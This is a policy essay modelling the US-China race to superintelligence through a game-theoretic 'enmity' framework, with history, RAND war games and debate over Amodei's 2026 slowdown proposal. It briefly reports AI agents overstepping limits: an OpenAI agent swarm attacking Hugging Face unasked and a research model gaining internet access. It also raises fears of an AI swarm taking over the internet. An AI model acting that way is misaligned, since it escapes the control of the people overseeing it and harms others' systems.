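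A secret race to superintelligence would be harder to hide than a germ laboratory, because it would need huge numbers of chips, enormous amounts of electricity and many of the country's best-known researchers. Those researchers would probably also stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that they were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI doesn't yet show the secrecy and controls of the nuclear arms race. Chinese companies still publish detailed technical reports and release their models. American companies, according to Chan, have become less willing to share their most advanced research, so Flyorov's reasoning would point to the United States.

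The other reply is that a careful government should plan for what its rival could do, because intentions can change in a week and capabilities take years to build. This is a good argument, since Chinese labs trail by months, and if Xi decided to race tomorrow he would start with several excellent companies. Outsiders might not notice the change at first, because the same systems serve civilian and military purposes. In an Oxford thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, Kot (2025) uses this difficulty to help explain why the rivalry is so intense.

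Planning for what China could do is a reason to protect model weights and watch for pooled chips, but it gives less support to running large risks immediately, because China's capability is also limited. China has about a ninth of America's computing power, and gathering scattered chips into one project would give American agencies time to react. If each side must assume the worst that the other could do, Chinese planners also have to assume that America will use superintelligence to dominate them. They have better evidence for this than Americans have for assuming the same of China, since the Trump administration's AI Action Plan opens by declaring a race for "global dominance".

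In the earlier worked example, a racer with an enmity of 0.9 should tolerate a 29% risk if it would still have a 50% chance of winning after holding back. If China isn't racing, that chance might be 65%, in which case the racer should tolerate only an 11% risk. A racer that thinks China is equally likely to be racing or not should tolerate about 20%.

### Two earlier overestimates

Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying with past cases in which groups with inside knowledge and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. The Cold War's "missile gap" roughly fits that description. The fear of a German atomic bomb was more innocent but had larger consequences.

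German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. The following August, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be working on a bomb. Refugee scientists who knew their German colleagues' abilities found the danger believable, and fear of it became a main reason for the Manhattan Project. Germany did have a uranium programme, but in 1942 its army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and the project stayed small. Its scientists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

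In November 1944 an Allied intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing how little progress the Germans had made toward an atomic bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project when he learned that Germany had given up, but hardly anyone followed him. By then the project employed over 100,000 people and had other purposes. The United States used the bomb against Japan, which had never been close to building one, and the Soviet Union hurried to make its own.

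The fear of a German atomic bomb was reasonable in 1939, because nobody could know whether Germany would choose to build one. The mistake was to keep racing after the reason for it had disappeared. A government that starts racing towards superintelligence because of China would need a way to notice if it was wrong about China, and the willingness to stop.

The belief in a missile gap began after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957. American intelligence agencies thought the Soviets could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, and the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave some of the highest estimates. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In September 1961, after studying satellite photographs, the agencies cut their estimate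 to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably about four.

The missile gap favoured the United States, which still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1962 Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for Soviet weakness, and the world came close to nuclear war. The Soviet Union then built missiles as fast as it could. By about 1970 it had more long-range land-based missiles than the United States, a lead Americans had wrongly believed it held a decade earlier.

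Intelligence agencies have also underestimated rivals, so a feared rival isn't always weaker than it looks. The CIA, for example, expected the first Soviet atomic test years later than it happened. Better information ended the belief in a missile gap, and satellites can find large data centres as well as count missile launchers. Khrushchev's boasts are also a reason for some caution when Chinese founders seeking investors announce that they will lead the world.

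### How the belief can make itself true

Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh were writing about the dangers of race rhetoric in 2017 (*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, 2018). Contributors to *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an essay collection from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, warn that describing AI as an arms race can become self-fulfilling whether or not the description is accurate, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

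Chips are the clearest case so far. China wanted a stronger chip industry long before anyone in Washington worried about AGI, and in 2014 it set out to lead the world in all the main parts of the business by 2030. But Chan says two rounds of American controls, under Trump and then Biden, alarmed the party and made self-sufficiency a priority. Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese companies had nearly 41%.

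Chan calls the result a "Manhattan Project-like program". China has the kind of national effort that American strategists fear, but its goal is chips. If that effort succeeds, it will remove the main obstacle to a Chinese race for superintelligence, if Beijing wants one. But the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the meantime, and their supporters can reasonably say that the delay comes at the most important moment.

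American statements also affect arguments inside China. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the United States published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant told a meeting there that the plan's opening line made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

The Chinese government showed the same suspicion in its response to Dario Amodei in September 2026. Amodei had proposed that AI companies slow down, while asking Washington to keep advanced chips from China. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry took his essay as more evidence that America seeks "technological hegemony in AI". The ministry treated a company leader's personal essay as if it were American policy.

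The Global Times, a party newspaper, gathered three researchers who made the case in more detail. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, pointed out that Amodei accepts that slowing AI will eventually require China's cooperation, yet openly wants to widen the American lead first. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University observed that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, who directs robotics research in Shenzhen, said that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company is no longer an ordinary company but "strategic infrastructure".

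Liu was describing an American company, but the reasoning applies equally to DeepSeek or Moonshot. A Chinese official who accepted it would have grounds to close the companies' models and pool their chips, the two changes that would show China had joined the race. In *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, Rhodium Group calls the existing exchange of controls and countermeasures a "snowball effect" and expects a cornered China to look for leverage in places such as the Taiwan Strait.

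The case for racing is weaker if it might provoke China to race too. Suppose that China isn't racing now and that a careful United States has a 65% chance of winning. Racing raises that chance to 70% if China doesn't respond, but lowers it to 60% if China joins in. The other figures come from the worked example, with an enmity of 0.9. If China is equally likely to respond or not, racing leaves the chance of winning at 65%, and the highest tolerable risk of disaster is the 5% that a careful project already carries. If China is certain to respond, racing would be a mistake even if it carried no risk of disaster. None of this applies if China will race whatever the United States does, but China's conduct so far gives little reason to assume that.

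## How the belief has affected decisions

In the model, someone who expects a rival's win to be permanent will tolerate much more danger than someone who doesn't. It is harder to establish whether real people behave this way, because no government has yet had to choose between a known risk of disaster and a rival's victory. The evidence comes from simulated crises, the 2026 debate about slowing AI down, and what officials and companies did while they talked about winning.

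### Simulated crises

RAND, an American research organisation, invites people to role-play the government's response to sudden advances in AI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company says it has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support.

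Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in another *Infinite Potential* report, describe the format shared by all of RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises. Between ten and 16 people meet for two hours, usually playing the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The story is set 12 to 18 months ahead, in a world otherwise like today's. An expert briefs the players, who then discuss their aims and choose which courses of action to recommend. In the second turn the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and at the end the players look back at their first choices. RAND analysts then use the notes to identify the judgements on which the players' decisions depended.

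Rich Girven of RAND says it ran nine scenarios a total of 52 times in a year, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders among the players. Smith and colleagues give the exact mix of players for one of the other scenarios, Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times in 2025. Of its 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts, nearly half of them junior. In one run all 11 players had worked in government, and in another only one of 12 had. If the Two Moonshots groups had a similar mix, many of their players were analysts who had never made such decisions themselves.

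The Two Moonshots players disagreed about what reaching AGI first would bring. Those who thought it would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal processes. Players' views of that advantage also affected how seriously they considered steps that would help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder China's progress or speed up America's. Those who stressed safety were prepared to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China.

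The model would predict this split, because the players disagreed about how bad it would be to lose and how bad an AI disaster would be, and those two judgements determine e.

But the exercises can't show that the belief caused the aggression. Players who already favoured a hard line on China may have found a first-mover advantage easier to believe in. The scenario also included a Chinese crash programme, which is the part of the belief least supported by China's actual conduct. The aggressive responses often included more investment, looser energy regulation and access to classified data for AI companies, none of which necessarily makes a disaster more likely.

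Girven says RAND's goal is preparedness, not prediction, and Smith and colleagues recommend games for finding out which factors matter in a problem that nobody understands well yet. Two Moonshots identified one such factor, whether AGI would give a lasting advantage. The players wanted the government to be able to assess this quickly because so much else depended on it. To measure how beliefs about this affect decisions, RAND could tell a random half of the groups that American intelligence expects the advantage to last, and the other half that it expects rivals to catch up within a year. It could then ask every player for the highest risk of losing control that they would accept.

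The Robot Insurgency runs come a little closer to such a test, because the players considered several explanations of one event. In the scenario, a cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. Players said that if China was responsible, the attack was an act of war and America should act to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. They thought the two responses were incompatible. So the same players could see China as the enemy or as an indispensable partner, depending on what they thought the main danger was.

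Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) report similar impressions from an older game, *Intelligence Rising*, in which players explore possible AI futures. Facilitators who had run 43 sessions over four years concluded that races are destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial to avoiding catastrophe. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a game's designers decide how dangerous racing is when they write the rules.

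### A slowdown no longer than the lead

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months.

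He proposed that each company give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first of these steps.

The belief limits how far the plan can go. In a passage that Bauschard quotes and criticises, Amodei says that democracies can slow down only by the length of American companies' lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed any more, the Chinese projects could pull ahead, which he thinks would put the United States and the world in grave danger. He expects those projects to run the risks of misaligned AI that American companies are working to prevent. Even if they avoided disaster, he writes, they would be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with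 drones. In the model's terms, he gives the rival both a high e and a high q, the chance that its project ends in disaster.

Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. With an American lead of three to nine months, his own limit on slowing down would leave him between three and 21 months short of the time he wants. He could make up the difference if Chinese progress also slowed, either because Chinese labs depend heavily on American models or because China agreed to slow down. America's lead in computing power, which Forethought's analysis relies on, might also give him more time than the lead in months suggests. Otherwise, the belief would make him give up much of the time he wants.

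How reasonable the limit is depends on the danger that remains once the lead is used up. Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that slowing by the whole lead still leaves America a 70% chance of finishing first, and that slowing further would cut this to 50% but reduce the risk of disaster to 5%. Someone with an enmity of 0.9 should slow further if the danger would otherwise exceed 29%, and someone with an enmity of 0.37 should if it would exceed 14%. A strict rule never to fall behind would make sense only for someone who thought the remaining danger was below their threshold.

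In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei says that the right choices can make the risks of building AI very small, and rejects the idea that it is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. He calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but doesn't say what evidence would lead it to that conclusion.

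### Trump's reply and the critics

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI publicly agreed with Amodei. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that the three men's companies build most of the models America is using to race China. They also had support among their staff. In July, 1,134 employees of AI labs had signed a letter asking the government to build the means to pace development, and OpenAI's chief scientist had said that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed.

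President Trump downplayed the need for limits on AI development on 13 September. He told journalists that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there, "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He said the government could add guardrails but blamed the calls for them on unnamed "negative forces". The next day he said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). In the same round of comments he attacked a "sick conspiracy" against AI (CNA, *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount*, 2026).

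Trump's refusal is a poor example of the belief making a leader accept more risk, because he said that his critics were "bringing up things that won't happen". Someone who thinks the danger is close to zero will race even if losing would do little harm, so we can infer almost nothing from his refusal about how bad he thinks a Chinese victory would be. The belief may still have influenced him indirectly, since people who want to race have a reason to play down the danger. He also suggested that winning would help to deal with the risks.

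Vice President JD Vance's reasoning was much closer to that in the model. In May 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the government could pause AI development if it became dangerous. Vance took the danger seriously, but said he didn't know, because China might not pause, and Americans might then find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

Republican leaders in Congress took a middle position. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, wanted "some guardrails" so that AI "doesn't run away", but not if they would make America lose its edge over China. He called losing that edge a national security threat, and proposed getting the industry's leaders into one room to work out an approach.

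Others attacked the plan as a favour to Beijing. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) argues that a country can win either by publishing the most widely used open models, and so owning the ecosystem everyone else builds on, or by reaching superintelligence first. He thinks Amodei's plan threatens both. Inspectors inside labs, tests before release and an owner who can withdraw a faulty model don't suit models that anyone can download and modify. China already leads in open models, and Leavy reports that people downloaded Qwen, a Chinese model family, three billion times in six months.

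Only his second kind of victory fits the winner-take-all belief. A country that loses the competition for users loses money and influence, some of which it can win back with a better product. In the worked example, a loss of 0.1 justifies a risk of only 6.4%. Someone who switches from one meaning of "winning" to the other mid-argument can make a contest over market share seem as urgent as avoiding permanent defeat.

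The belief has also entered military discussion. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, the former Pentagon official Mark Beall warns that countries may be more tempted to wage preemptive war as they come to see AGI as a decisive and perhaps permanent advantage. He says that people in war colleges, military journals and Silicon Valley already talk of strikes on data centres, which he calls irresponsible. Such talk is far from a decision, but it is an early sign of where the belief could lead. Frelinger and Mueller, critics at RAND, likewise say that the expectation of an overwhelming and enduring advantage drives an all-out race.

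### Which race the government has been running

Time's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* reports that fear of losing the technological lead to China defines the Trump administration's approach to AI more than any other belief. David Sacks said that China would win if America hobbled itself with unnecessary regulation. If a winner-take-all belief guided American policy, we would expect the government not only to resist safety rules but also to keep advanced chips and the best models away from China, since a rival would need them to win the race.

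The White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. The plan promises to remove "red tape" and tells federal agencies to steer AI funding away from states with burdensome AI rules. According to its opening lines, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will "set global AI standards and reap broad economic and military benefits", which is Leavy's first kind of victory. The plan also encourages American companies to publish open models, which rivals can download. A government that expected one model to decide the future would be unlikely to want that.

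The plan's call for better enforcement of export controls does fit the stronger belief. But the plan also recommends research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and testing the most advanced models for national security risks. A government that would accept any danger to win would have little reason to do either.

Chip sales are harder to reconcile with the belief. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier controls. It reversed the decision in July. In December Trump also allowed sales of the H200, which was more powerful than any chip Chinese companies were making at the time.

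Anyone who opposes safety rules because the race with China is too close should find chip sales to China far more alarming. By Astral Codex Ten's estimate, the rules would reduce America's lead in computing power by 1–2%. Suppose America has nine units of computing power to China's one. Moving chips equal to 0.2% of the American total to China would shrink that ratio by 2%, as much as the rules would at the top of the estimated range. Moving one full unit would cut the ratio to four to one.

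Sacks answered that selling chips keeps China dependent on American technology and starves Huawei of customers. That could be right if AGI is a decade or more away and the contest is about whose technology the world uses. If AGI might arrive within a few years, the tradeoff is a bad one, because China would have the extra chips when they mattered most, and Huawei's growth would matter less. Some people in Washington did apply the stronger belief consistently. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chaired the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, objected to the H200 sales, as did many Democrats.

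### Pauses and public opinion

OpenAI's decisions in 2026 also seem hard to reconcile with the belief that any delay might let China dominate the world. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, according to Axios. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI describes that episode in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

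But OpenAI's two pauses add up to about 25 days, and the first covered only part of the work. That is less than a third of the American lead, even on the lowest estimate of three months. Pauses that short hardly reduce the chance of winning, so a sensible believer would make them after an accident. Pauses longer than the American lead would be stronger evidence against the belief.

The American public is much less willing to hurry. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of adults said that AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% said too slowly. In a 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that promotes American competitiveness in AI, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, and 9% preferred to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules.

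These answers suggest that most Americans either think losing the race would do little harm (a low e) or think the danger is high. The answers don't show which, and a general question about speed doesn't prompt people to imagine permanent Chinese rule. Opponents of regulation who bring up China are asking voters to imagine that, and some might then answer differently.

### Commercial motives

A simpler explanation for much of this conduct is that companies want to make money and politicians want growth. Lighter regulation and chip sales both help American companies, but only lighter regulation helps America reach AGI before China. When commercial interests conflicted with winning the race, the administration chose sales. Sacks, who argued for both policies, is a technology investor.

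Commercial competition also explains why Anthropic doesn't slow down on its own, which fear of China doesn't. If one American company slowed down for a month, America's lead would barely change, because the others would carry on. But the company would lose customers to its American competitors and might fall behind them. Amodei acknowledges the pressure and warns that commercial incentives can produce a "race to the bottom". He asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate. Sacks replied that the companies set the pace themselves and could simply agree not to build superintelligence. His point about who controls the pace was fair, but he ignored the legal problem.

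Another reason Amodei gives for staying in front is that Anthropic can do more to move other companies towards safer practices if it leads, though he concedes that leading also speeds up the whole field. This is the "saviour premium" again, but with American companies as the rivals, so it would be a reason to keep up with OpenAI even if China had no AI industry.

Commercial motives explain less about Amodei's politics. In November he proposed a legal speed limit on his own company's research, which a company that cared only about profit would have little reason to do. The limit might slow Anthropic's competitors too, and Anthropic would benefit from the export controls he wants to keep. But he could have asked for the controls without the speed limit, as many in the industry do.

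People who fear a Chinese victory have still accepted many precautions when they didn't expect to lose the lead as a result. Two weeks after Trump blamed "negative forces", he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that, according to Amodei, favours steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Washington also moved to set up a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents. Proposals that might let China catch up, such as a long slowdown, met the most resistance. The model predicts this pattern too, because fear of losing raises the tolerated risk only when holding back would reduce the chance of winning. It also implies that the belief harms safety most when the race is close, and that an official who exaggerates how close it is can block a precaution without saying how much danger the country should accept.

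## Whether racing makes sense if the belief is true

Even if all five claims in the winner-take-all belief are true, racing could be a mistake, because the rival can follow the same reasoning, and what each country gains by racing depends on what the other does. Some versions of the race are a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other chooses, and people who think a race is unavoidable often describe it this way. But accepting the belief doesn't establish which version the two countries are in.

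### Three games

If two countries can each race or hold back, each can end up racing alone, holding back alone, racing while its rival also races, or holding back while its rival also holds back. Game theorists classify the situation by how the countries rank these four outcomes.

| Game | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race alone | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back alone |
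| Trust dilemma | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
| Chicken | Race alone | Both hold back | Hold back alone | Both race |

In the prisoner's dilemma, police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both stay silent than if they both betray each other. In the AI version, both countries race, although each would prefer that neither did. A promise to stop is unlikely to hold unless somebody can enforce it.

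In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, a country wants to hold back if its rival holds back and to race if its rival races. Mutual restraint is stable if each country expects it of the other, but so is a race. An agreement to hold back therefore doesn't need enforcement, but each country has to be confident that the other is keeping it.

In a game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. A crash is the worst outcome for both, so countries in this position each want to do the opposite of what their rival does. The danger is that both will try to look as if they will never give way.

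### A worked example

On the earlier scale, a country values its own safe win at 1, an AI disaster at 0 and its rival's safe win at 1 − e. In this example, if both countries hold back, nobody builds superintelligence, both keep their independence, and each values the result at 0.8. A country that races alone wins the race for certain but runs a risk r of disaster. It gets 1 − r on average, and the other country gets (1 − e)(1 − r). If both race, they cut more corners and the risk rises to 40%. Each has an even chance of winning and gets 0.6(1 − e/2) on average.

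| Enmity and risk of a lone race | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0.9, r = 10% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.09 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| e = 0.9, r = 30% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.07 | Trust dilemma |
| e = 0.18, r = 10% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.74 | Chicken |
| e = 0.18, r = 30% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.57 | Holding back is always better |

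If the rival is holding back, the decision to race depends only on r, because the rival won't win whether or not the country races. Racing is tempting if the risk is below 20%. If the rival is racing, enmity also matters. When a lone race carries a 10% risk, a country should race too if its e is above 0.5. At a 30% risk, the threshold is 0.25.

So even someone who fully believes in winner-take-all should hold back if the rival does, as long as racing alone is dangerous enough. The threshold depends on how much the believer values a world in which nobody has superintelligence. If they value that world at 0.8, the threshold is a 20% risk. If they value it at 0.9, as someone might who thinks extinction is far worse than doing without superintelligence, the threshold is 10%.

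A country that holds the belief still has to trust its rival to hold back. In the trust dilemma in the table, a country with an e of 0.9 should hold back only if it is at least 72% sure that its rival will too, compared with 50% for a country with an e of 0.5. Dread of losing doesn't give a country a reason to race against a rival that holds back, but it means that wrongly trusting the rival does more harm.

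### What the two sides agree to do

Katzke and Futerman think that a race to superintelligence would be a trust dilemma. They grant that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. But because of the dangers of war, loss of control and a seizure of power at home, they conclude that each country would rather no one built superintelligence than build it itself. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

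With those numbers, a country needs to be only 11% sure of its rival's restraint for restraint to be the better choice, mainly because the gap between 10 and 2 is so large. Katzke and Futerman say their analysis holds even if states only mildly prefer mutual restraint. They are right that the game would still be a trust dilemma, but it would be much harder to escape, as the 72% in the example above shows.

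RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reached a more mixed result in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They assume that one of two countries will certainly build AGI. Each country either keeps a baseline pace or accelerates, giving less priority to limiting risks. The first to finish gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as misuse, uncontrolled AI and war between great powers. A country that keeps the baseline pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x, less than one half, of finishing first.

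Accelerating against a baseline rival raises a country's chance of winning from one half to 1 − x, for a gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B) at a shared cost of c. If the gain is larger than the cost, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the cost is larger, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the same two stable outcomes as the trust dilemma. With invented values of A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 80 = 16, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if c is below 16.

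The winner-take-all belief is that B is close to zero. In this model, that makes a prisoner's dilemma more likely because it increases the gap between A and B. But in the worked example, fear of losing had no effect on the temptation to race against a restrained rival.

The two results differ because "holding back" means different things. Abraham and colleagues' baseline pace is a slower, more careful race that somebody still wins, while Katzke and Futerman mean an agreement that nobody builds superintelligence. If the countries in the worked example agreed to a careful, perfectly safe race, each would have an even chance of losing, so the agreement would be worth 1 − e/2 to each. At an e of 0.9 that is 0.55, and a country sure of winning by cheating would be tempted to cheat at any risk below 45%. At an e of 0.18 it is 0.91, and cheating would be tempting only at risks below 9%.

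A firm believer should therefore expect both sides to cheat on an agreement that only makes the race safer, and should have more hope for one that removes the prospect of losing. Many believers prefer the weaker kind because they would have to give up less.

Abraham and colleagues describe their model as "mathematically neutral", but it assumes that AGI is certain to arrive. This rules out an agreement not to build AGI, which is the agreement a believer would have most reason to keep. The researchers acknowledge that the model also assumes that both countries see the same risks and rewards, that one reckless country creates as much danger as two, and that neither can profit by letting the other go first and copying the result.

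### Many rounds instead of one

Countries change their pace over time, so in a second version of their model, Abraham and colleagues let the two countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. AGI has a fixed chance of arriving in each round, and until it does, the countries also earn something from ordinary AI. Each country can threaten to accelerate for ever if the other accelerates once.

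With the numbers above and a shared cost of 6, a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that in every round without AGI, each country earns 3 if both keep to the baseline and 2 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns 5. Restraint then survives as long as the chance of AGI arriving in each round is below about 36%. Above that, the benefits of cooperation don't last long enough to outweigh the chance of winning at once.

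Cooperation would therefore be easiest while AGI seemed far away and would weaken as AGI approached. David Tan also expected cooperation to weaken in the last days of a race. An agreement that depended only on the threat of future racing would probably fail when it mattered most. It would need inspections or some other arrangement that still worked near the end.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is less hopeful about repetition. In Root's first model, also a prisoner's dilemma, the United States and China can sabotage each other. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both choose sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse,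 misaligned AI and the spread of the technology to others.

These models have different set-ups, but in each of them a large enough shared danger can make restraint reasonable. They also assume that both governments know about the danger. A government that thinks the risk is close to zero will see a prisoner's dilemma and race, even if its rival sees a trust dilemma, and the rival will then have to race as well. Persuading one government that AI is dangerous may achieve little unless the other is also persuaded and each knows that the other is.

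### A rival's reason to attack

A country that expects to lose a winner-take-all race could also try to stop the leader. The argument that racing defeats its own purpose rests mainly on this possibility. If superintelligence can overcome a nuclear arsenal, a country building it threatens the survival of every nuclear power that isn't its ally, which gives each of them a reason to attack before the project is finished.

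Katzke and Futerman consider three ways in which the United States might avoid this:

- China might not have noticed what superintelligence could do. But then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either.
- The United States might hide the project. That would mean concealing its electricity use, its supply chains and the movements of its researchers.
- China might think it had a good chance of winning. But then the race would be so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

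Spies make the problem worse. Racing gives the United States no lasting lead if China can steal the American project's results, but security good enough to keep the spies out gives China a stronger reason to attack.

The scale used above shows how strong the motive to attack could be. Suppose that the leader's project is safe and certain to win, and that an attack would either stop it, returning both countries to 0.8, or start a war as bad as an AI disaster. A follower with an e of 0.9 expects only 0.1 if it does nothing, so it should accept up to an 87% chance of war. With an e of 0.37, the figure for someone who gives each of the first three claims a 70% chance, it should accept up to a 21% chance. With an e of 0.18, it should never attack.

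If the follower with an e of 0.9 still had an even chance of winning, it would accept a 31% chance of war instead of 87%. A secure lead protects a country against losing the race, but it also makes a rival who shares the belief most desperate.

A racer should add this danger to the risk of an AI disaster. In the earlier case, where racing raises the chance of winning from 50% to 70%, someone with an e of 0.9 would accept up to a 29% risk of disaster. If racing also brings a 10% chance of a catastrophic war that holding back would avoid, that limit falls to 21%. It falls to 11% if the chance of war is 20%, and if the chance of war is above 28%, racing isn't worthwhile even if the AI is perfectly safe.

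### How likely a preventive attack is

Rendall and colleagues see several reasons why a state might not launch a preventive attack over AI. Policymakers who have never seen superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not destroy a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless.

They don't find this entirely reassuring. In the Cuban missile crisis the United States risked nuclear war rather than let the balance of power shift, and a government might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was improving explosively. An AI race would also increase tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

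Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, adds that China might not want to stop the United States. It could let the Americans build AGI first, steal or copy the results, and rely on using them better. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that belonged to a private company. A government that plans to copy AGI doesn't fully hold the winner-take-all belief, since it expects to gain a good deal from coming second.

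Mueller is more worried about small attacks than about open war. A government could sabotage equipment, corrupt software, bribe or kill researchers, or threaten investors. Some of these methods are cheap and hard to trace, so the threat of retaliation may not deter them. A small attack can also lead to a larger conflict. He adds that the leader might attack a follower to protect its monopoly.

Mueller recommends that a country in the lead avoid overselling what AGI could do for its military power. American officials and company leaders who say that the winner will dominate the world therefore give China a reason to consider an attack. Mueller concedes that the US government has little control over the message, because companies and individuals attract investment by making the largest claims.

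### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose using the threat of attack to prevent a race. They call the proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and model it on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Any state that made an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The three think the leading AI powers are already in this situation.

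A believable threat of sabotage could turn the prisoner's dilemma in the table into a trust dilemma without any treaty. In the table, a lone racer gets 0.9, compared with 0.8 if both countries hold back. Suppose that successful sabotage would stop the project and leave both countries at 0.7. Racing alone would then be worse than both holding back, as long as sabotage had more than an even chance of working.

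Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that the threat to attack a rival's AI project isn't credible, has no clear threshold and makes conflict more likely. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but no single training run or experiment marks the start of a bid for dominance, so a government might act too late or attack a project that posed no danger. Mazarr would rely instead on mutual restraint, assurances and making each country harder to harm.

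Two other differences weaken the comparison with mutual assured destruction, which works because retaliation is almost impossible to prevent and would be ruinous. Sabotage can fail, and a country that keeps copies of its models elsewhere may lose only a few weeks. Mueller notes that the size and variety of America's AI industry make it hard to cripple. Katzke and Futerman observe that a single secret "Manhattan Project"-style programme would be an easier target. The policy most closely associated with the winner-take-all belief would therefore also be the most exposed to sabotage.

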